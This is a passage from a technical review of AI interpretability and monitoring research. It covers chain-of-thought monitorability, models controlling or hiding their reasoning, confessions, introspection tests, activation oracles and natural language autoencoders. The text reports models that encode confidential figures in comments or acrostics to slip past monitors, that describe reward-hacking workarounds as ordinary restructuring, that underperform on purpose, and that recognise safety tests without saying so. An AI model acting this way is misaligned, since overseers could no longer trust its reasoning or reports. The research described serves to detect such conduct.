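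Some of these tests generalize the hint experiment. They make a controlled change to the prompt or the surroundings and check whether the monitor can detect its influence on the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took on a task with few possible solutions, or predict a property of the output, such as whether it contains a reward hack.

The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

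g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and correctly clears 80% of the honest attempts scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every attempt as cheating catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest attempts, so it scores 0.

When the monitor had access to only the reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap was therefore especially wide when OpenAI ran both models at medium reasoning effort, and narrower when it compared longer reasoning of equal length. A monitor can't find evidence in an empty chain of thought, even if the model is honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in a different way, by writing at length but omitting the hint.

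Sol still did better at longer, equal lengths in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and the other on how a patient's opinion influences answers to health questions. In both, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Turpin and colleagues had found much the same pattern three years earlier. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the restriction. OpenAI does not consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment, but says it is consistent with more motivated reasoning.

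Astra scored as more monitorable than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. On the health questions, part of the improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often cited the patient's opinion, so a user could learn something from the answer that the reasoning had left out. The higher score meant less in a test where both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures. Astra scored higher there because it hid the figures badly, usually in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

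As that example shows, the measure is limited because monitorability depends on the monitor's skill and how well the model conceals things, as well as on whether the reasoning is faithful. Some of the smaller differences between Astra and Sol came from the monitor's mistakes or its disagreements with the grader.

### Reasoning that the model can control

If a model can write whatever reasoning it is told to and still answer correctly, readers have less cause to trust the reasoning. CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, measures this ability. It pairs ordinary test questions with instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case, and checks whether the model follows them. Because longer text is harder to control, OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9%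 of the time, Sol 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

In one example, the models had to name the official once called the "masked man on the white horse" and were told to think about anything else. In their reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the instruction and then named William Clark, an official under President Reagan. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the correct answer. Its reasoning contained no step towards the answer, so it must have recalled the name internally.

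Like OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning. According to Cheng, it does so even better than the models current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when it was released because CoT-Control did not yet exist.

Recalling a name is easy, and Astra seems less able to control its reasoning on harder tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide its working for a difficult task inside unrelated text. When a task required written reasoning, that reasoning was visible. This agrees with METR's results and suggests that the main risk comes from tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

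When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, it completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not work through the problem in its answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of task models can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold with Astra, although OpenAI cautions that test questions in the training data could have inflated that estimate. METR's argument still holds for tasks too long for Astra to do without written reasoning, but there are now fewer of those.

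The cause is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading put no significant pressure on Astra's reasoning, so the explanation for Google's small run probably doesn't apply. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the same way with previous models. The increase was correlated with Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning. Perhaps a model that needs the text less can more easily write something else there, but a correlation cannot establish this.

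Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was instructed to do so, and in other tests it was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. But merely telling it about a monitor sometimes made it shorten its reasoning. OpenAI expects that further declines of this size would soon make it much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating ways to reverse the trend, as well as alternatives that involve reading the model's activations or training it to confess what it has done.

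## Training a language model to report on its own internals

Researchers can use reverse-engineering to check a model's written reasoning against its activations. They run an experiment on a network, write the result as a sentence, and train a language model to produce that sentence when asked about the experiment. Rewarding a model for right answers or training it on reasons that people wrote does not provide this check.

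In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of experiment in which they trained language models to report on their own internals. They also looked for privileged access, the advantage a model may have over other models in describing its own internals.

### Experimental results as labels

Let M be the target model, q a question about it and T the experiment that answers the question. The label is T(M, q), and a second model, the explainer, learns by minimising

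loss = −log p(T(M, q) | q)

averaged over many questions. Here p is the probability that the explainer gives to the label. If it gives each word of "names of capital cities" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 2.77. If it gives each word 0.9, the loss is 0.42. Camburu and colleagues used the same kind of loss, but with labels that people had written.

The explainer had three tasks:

- **Describing a feature.** Given a direction v in the target's residual stream, it states what kind of text activates v.
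- **Predicting a patch.** Given a prompt and an activation from another prompt, it states whether patching in that activation would change the target's answer, and to what.
- **Predicting a deletion.** Given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", it states what the target would answer without the hint.

Since v is a list of numbers, not a word, the researchers put it where a word's embedding would normally go. They kept the target frozen throughout. The explainer started as either a copy of the target or a different model.

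### Describing features

The main target was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues took features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on its residual stream, with their automated labels from Neuronpedia, and held back 1,550 features for testing. A language model rated how well each new description matched the existing label. Whole activations have no labels, so the researchers used a simulation test for them. Both scores are out of 100.

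| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prepared map | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar feature in the training data, so Llama's 18-point lead over it shows that the trained explainer does more than look up labels. The lead over the untrained model is much smaller on whole activations, although the untrained model's score is the best of five attempts with v at different strengths.

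The explainer also learns from mistaken labels. Li and colleagues read 100 of the explainer's descriptions that had scored zero and blamed the existing label in 43.5% of cases and the explainer in about 27%. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than". It was labeled as detecting technical terms about computation, but the explainer correctly described it as detecting contrasts. Training can evidently smooth out random errors in the labels, but it cannot correct an error that most labels share, such as describing only a feature's strongest activations.

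### Predicting patches and deletions

For the other two tasks, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to explain itself and the other. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Deleting a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
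| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, and neither could do the tasks without training. Untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but removing it changed the answer on about two-thirds of the test questions. This resembles models' failure to acknowledge hints in their written reasoning.

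The patching result depends little on the patched activation. When Li and colleagues omitted the activation from the question, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still higher than Llama's score with the activation. Much of Qwen's advantage therefore seems to come from the text of the prompt. A copy of Qwen processes that text much as the original does, so it may be able to predict the original's answer.

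### Privileged access or similar activations?

Li and colleagues attribute the lead over other models to privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. By one of the paper's measures, the two models' activations on the same text are 97% similar, compared with 0.1% for Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B.

The 70-billion-parameter model provides more evidence that similarity matters. Its activations have twice as many dimensions as the target's, so it needs a linear map to convert one into the other. When this map started from random numbers, the model scored 63.9. First training the map to bring the two models' activations for the same text close together raised the score to 74.1, closing about five-sixths of the gap to the target's score. For whole activations, this preliminary training closed a little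 over half of the gap. Qwen's map also started from random numbers, so its score may understate what an unrelated model can do.

Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 when explaining its own features, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on the same features. A close relative that is better at answering questions can evidently explain a model better than the model itself can. Li and colleagues accept that similar activations predict good explanations. This similarity is useful in practice because a model needs few examples to learn to describe activations like its own. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on held-out features, while Qwen reached only 35%. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that an adapter, a set of only a few thousand added weights, is enough to make a model's descriptions of its own activations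 more reliable. But these results do not establish that a model has access to itself that no other model could have.

Strictly speaking, these explainers do not even describe themselves. Training changes the copy's weights, while the labels still describe the frozen original. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens when the two diverge. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a hint, using labels collected before training, and added a penalty for changes in its ordinary behaviour:

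loss = (explanation error) + λ · (change in behaviour)

The behaviour still changed slightly. When the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues then patched activations at many places in the model. With the penalty, patches that affected the answer more also tended to affect the explanation more (a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without it). This is better evidence of a link between explanation and behaviour than a high score on the labels, because an explainer that had only memorised the old labels would not follow the new behaviour. However, models trained on labels from a different model that behaved similarly often showed the same effect, so the labels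 need not come from the model itself.

### Predicting its own behaviour

MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes descriptions of a model's behaviour from descriptions of its internal mechanisms, such as features and circuits. A prediction of how deleting a hint would affect the model's answer describes behaviour. A model could predict this accurately without being able to report anything about how it chose its answer.

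Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had already tested for privileged access using behaviour alone. They asked models to predict features of their own replies to a given prompt, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on facts about its own replies, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap.

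They also trained GPT-4o to imitate another model's replies, using no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and extracts the property it is asked about. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" in the middle layers and the second letter, "u", in later ones. This would explain why the models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a story is too long to simulate in a single pass. Such a simulation would be a form of privileged access, but it would reveal only what the model would write and not why.

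The advantage disappeared when the question was what would influence Llama's answer. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Li and colleagues later used different models and found a large advantage on questions about hints.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a wider range of behaviour. They used an AI agent to find odd responses to real users' prompts and test what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour.

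Training helped, but Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access. They used Qwen3-8B and a Llama-3.1-8B model, almost the same pair as Li and colleagues, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the conversation, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better. They are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. Privileged access may be a fragile effect, or a model may have to learn its own general habits before it can use any inside information, and learning them would take more data when the behaviours are so varied.

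Results from models without special training also conflict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their answers, then checked whether the explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behaviour on related questions. A model's own explanations helped more than those from models in other families, even stronger ones. But in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models on topics including grammar and found no such self-knowledge. They also point out that large differences between models make results like Binder and colleagues' hard to interpret.

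Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a correct self-report counts as introspection only if the model has better access to its internals than an outsider does. They tested for such access using sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models. Anyone who reads a bizarre sentence can guess that the temperature was high, so a correct guess is little evidence that a model has access to its internals.

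### Reporting what training has instilled

A model might still be able to report the factors that drive its decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. He always took the flat with the higher

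score = Σ ωᵢ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the value of attribute i and ωᵢ a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw the choices but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated how much weight the models gave each attribute from their new choices, then asked the models in separate conversations to state the weights. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions that had not been trained on the example choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the higher correlations. Training the models to state the correct weights for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

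A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%, so the reports are informative but far from exact. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. A test of privileged access would require asking a different model, trained on the same choices, to state the first model's weights.

Developers would like similar reports about behaviour they did not intend to train. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that makes these versions state their behaviour when asked. They tested it on 56 other models that earlier researchers had trained to behave badly and not admit it. An AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of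 cases with the adapter and in 53% with the next-best tool.

The adapter also raises false alarms. On two models that deliberately underperform in tests, 33.0% of its reports mentioned underperformance of some kind, compared with 15.8% of those on models without this behaviour. Another model had learned 52 related behaviours that exploited flaws in its scoring system. The adapter revealed 16 of them but never the underlying aim of getting a high score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapter's success ranged from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how developers had trained it into the model. The paper proposes training a separate adapter for each model on that model's own fine-tuning data.

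### Noticing an injected concept

A more direct test is to change a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It reported one and related it to loudness or shouting.

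Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the internal state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. That influence is internal, and does not come from the model reading its own earlier words.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in that state before reporting it.

The experiment meets the second condition because Lindsey controlled the state. It meets the third because the model reported an injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. The fourth is the hardest to establish. Injecting the concept "love" makes the model more likely to write "love", so a model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" may not have recognised anything. Asking first whether there is an unusual thought makes that explanation less likely, because the injected concept does not make the word "yes" more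 likely. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence.

Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, and other models did worse. Successful reports could also include confabulated details. In the capital-letters example, the model called the thought "overly intense", a description nobody can check.

Success depends heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected injected concepts only 0.3% of the time by default. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. A general tendency to say "yes" would have raised false alarms more. The model could also partly identify the injected concept from a set of nine, but its answers carried only 1.05 of the 3.17 bits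 needed to identify it every time.

They also found clear signs of detection in the residual stream that weakened in the last layers. A model can therefore deny an injection even when its activations contain evidence of it. This is a serious weakness of self-reports, since researchers who read the activations directly would have found the evidence the model didn't report.

Some concepts are much easier to detect than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, which detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time. A linear formula applied to the concepts' directions predicted 44% of the variation in detection rates. The model may therefore be responding partly to certain kinds of direction, which would be a narrower ability than examining its own state.

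### Confessions about conduct

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) presented a different kind of self-report. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when asked. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

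In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to make the letter look correct. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how honest it is. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

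OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge. The model learned to fool the judge of its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, probably because telling the truth was easier than inventing a convincing story. Most missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or had not recognised its mistake. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

A confession reports what the model did, not the mechanism behind it. Anyone can count the 11 words in the first sentence of the letter, and the model could likewise have found its error by reading its own answer, which would fail Lindsey's third condition. Some confessions may draw on internal information, but the training does not compare them with activations or patching results. Li and colleagues' training does, but only on narrow questions about features and patches. A confession may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether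 a model cheated, but finding the circuit responsible would require looking inside the network.

Training a model to be honest about small things may also make it more honest about larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, after which it also tended to admit hidden objectives when questioned. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training it cannot affect the answer.

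Models that are not asked to confess disclose less when they have cheated. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied agents built on 44 model versions that had to deal with faulty tests. About 83% of the final reports from agents that did not cheat mentioned the problem, compared with about 51% of those from agents that cheated.

A detailed confession can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) questioned models with implanted bad behaviour, along with a control model that had none. The control still confessed to specific, alarming goals, such as maximising user engagement, and the details depended largely on the question.

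## Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can copy an activation out of a model and have a second language model describe it or answer questions about it, so they do not have to rely on the first model's account of itself. The explainers that Li, Guo and colleagues trained did this mainly for single features. More general activation-to-text models accept any activation, and Anthropic now uses one kind to examine its models before release.

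### Putting an activation in place of a word

An activation can replace a word's embedding in a model's input, as the feature directions did in Li, Guo and colleagues' study. For example, researchers can write the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" and replace the first three question marks with activations from the target model. A second model, the verbaliser, processes the activations along with the words and writes an answer.

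An early method called Patchscopes used a copy of the target, without further training, as the verbaliser. This is unreliable because a middle-layer activation is unlike the word embeddings a model normally receives. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained the verbaliser instead. To get activations with known contents, they gave the target an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and had another language model write questions and answers about that instruction. The verbaliser learned to answer the questions from the target's activations. In some examples, it received activations only from the conversation after the instruction, so it had to rely on traces the instruction had left in them.

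In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the verbalisers to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those the activations came from, a task that needs no labels and works with any text. They call such a verbaliser an activation oracle.

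They add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the question mark, after its second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks it to (0, 5), so h′ is (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle, which had never trained on activations from models altered in this way, identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It also beat the earlier internal methods on two other kinds of secret. On one of the three tasks, however, it did worse than simply having the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", which requires no access to the activations.

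Oracles often guess. Karvonen and colleagues had not trained theirs to express uncertainty, and it usually answered whether or not it had good grounds to. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to reduce false and vague answers, but the oracles' abilities improved only marginally.

### Does the answer come from the activation or the text?

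A verbaliser's correct answer may reveal nothing about the target model except which text it was processing, a problem researchers call text inversion. If that text contains "United States" and the question is about the currency, the verbaliser can recover "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers convey information beyond the input text. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the text and the question but no activations, and it averaged 64% accuracy across six sets of factual questions. A verbaliser that was given the activations and trained with Pan and colleagues' method also averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the question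 sets, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained verbaliser's. Accurate answers to such questions therefore do not show that a verbaliser has extracted anything the target model computed beyond the text itself.

They also trained targets on facts about invented people that the verbaliser had never seen. When the facts followed stereotypes, so that a person's name suggested a country, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. When the countries, foods and sports were themselves invented, it never gave a correct answer.

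In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser had learned the invented facts. Its answers matched those facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the target could not have supplied them. Some answers may have matched by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

Later work found that verbalisers can sometimes do better. On a similar test with shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% without training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 35%. Results on the secret-word test are also hard to explain by text inversion, because the prompt never contains the word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Three versions of one model, each with a different secret word, processed exactly the same text. The same verbaliser gave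 three different answers, so the differences must have come from the activations.

These replies show that verbalisers can report information that is not in the text. But they don't help a reader tell which parts of a single description came from the target and which came from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

### Readouts limited to single words

The logit lens is a simpler tool that uses a formula instead of a verbaliser. It applies the unembedding, normally the model's last step, to an activation from an earlier layer, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. For early layers, these tokens are often meaningless, because a network may use different directions for the same information at different depths.

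The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this with one matrix J per layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J measures how a small change in h alters the final activations at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Averaging keeps a concept's general tendency to make the model write a word and removes effects specific to one prompt.

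Suppose the unembedding maps the first of two numbers to "house" and the second to "rabbit", but a middle layer stores "rabbit" in the first. The logit lens then decodes the activation (2, 0) as "house". If later layers swap the two numbers, J swaps them too and gives (0, 2), which the unembedding correctly decodes as "rabbit".

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model counted to five. The readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lens involves no training on explanations, so it belongs with reverse-engineering, but it has some of the same uses as a verbaliser. For instance, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests.

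A list of words doesn't show what is fake or what the model does with that information. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, a restriction that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The online post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. How well the method works may depend on model size or on details of how researchers fit J. In October 2026 Anthropic described a version that fits J separately to clusters of similar activations and discards the noisy ones. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

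### How a natural language autoencoder works

Activation oracles need questions with known answers for much of their training, and a lens is limited to words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole sentences without anyone having to label the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with English text in place of the sparse code:

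1. The target processes a text, and the researchers save its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbaliser, a trained copy of the target, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, processes z and computes ĥ, an estimate of h.

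The two copies train together to minimise the average squared error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1.

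Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers start with supervised training, which they call a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

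The next stage uses no summaries. The reconstructor learns by regression, adjusting its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser samples words from a probability distribution, and the gradient cannot pass back through sampling, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as the basic reward. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the update makes those with below-average errors more likely. A penalty for moving far from the style it had after the warm start helps keep the text readable.

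The NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The loss does not require their descriptions to be true, but the descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions.

### Changing a planned rhyme

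Rhyming poetry was a good test because researchers already had evidence of what the activations should contain. Lindsey and colleagues had asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Using attribution graphs, they had found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

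Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. It also quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

To find out whether this activation influenced the rhyme, they edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction Δ, which they added to the real activation at the line break:

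h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. Using the difference removes any reconstruction errors that the two versions share. With α at 0.5 or more, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit" and switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts were less coherent, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

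A stricter test replaces the activation with the reconstructor's output for the edited text instead of adding a difference. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

The experiment is good evidence that the line break influences the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can turn an edit into a direction with the expected effect. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whatever the activation contained before.

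A second experiment avoided that problem by not naming the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and added the resulting direction at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. They also report that the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur on Anthropic's public service.

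Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had mentioned a penalty. The change in the model's choice would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation encodes a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

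### Unspoken awareness of being tested

NLAs may be most useful for detecting things that a model does not write down. For example, a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, and its written reasoning may not mention that it has recognised the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. For each conversation, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies, produced a description at each token, and had a grading model check the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 took the situation to be a test. They counted a conversation as aware if at least one description showed such signs. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

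By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never expressed any suspicion in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Conversations from real use served as controls. Fewer than 1% of conversations on Anthropic's chat service were counted as showing awareness of being tested. Two of 50 conversations (4%) from the company's internal use of its coding tool were also counted, and both were about designing evaluations. This suggests that the measure can respond to testing as a topic as well as to the model's belief that it is being tested.

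Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the researchers tried to change it in two ways. First, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. For instance, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were within the noise. Second, they added or subtracted a direction that represents being tested. On six evaluations, measured awareness rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.

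Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation recording how artificial the prompt looks, or that it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way. The second experiment partly addresses this objection, because the prompt stayed the same. But the researchers computed the direction by comparing a prompt about being tested with one that wasn't, so it may represent the topic of testing rather than a belief. The results show that something in Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from real use without appearing in its output, but they don't show that it is a belief.

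The percentages are not calibrated either. An awareness figure of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. The figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 1% chance of counting as aware, 39% of conversations would count as aware with 50 sampled tokens and 63% with 100. The measure can also miss awareness that the model openly expresses. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. Even the descriptions at tokens right next to such a statement did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

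### How much of the text is confabulated

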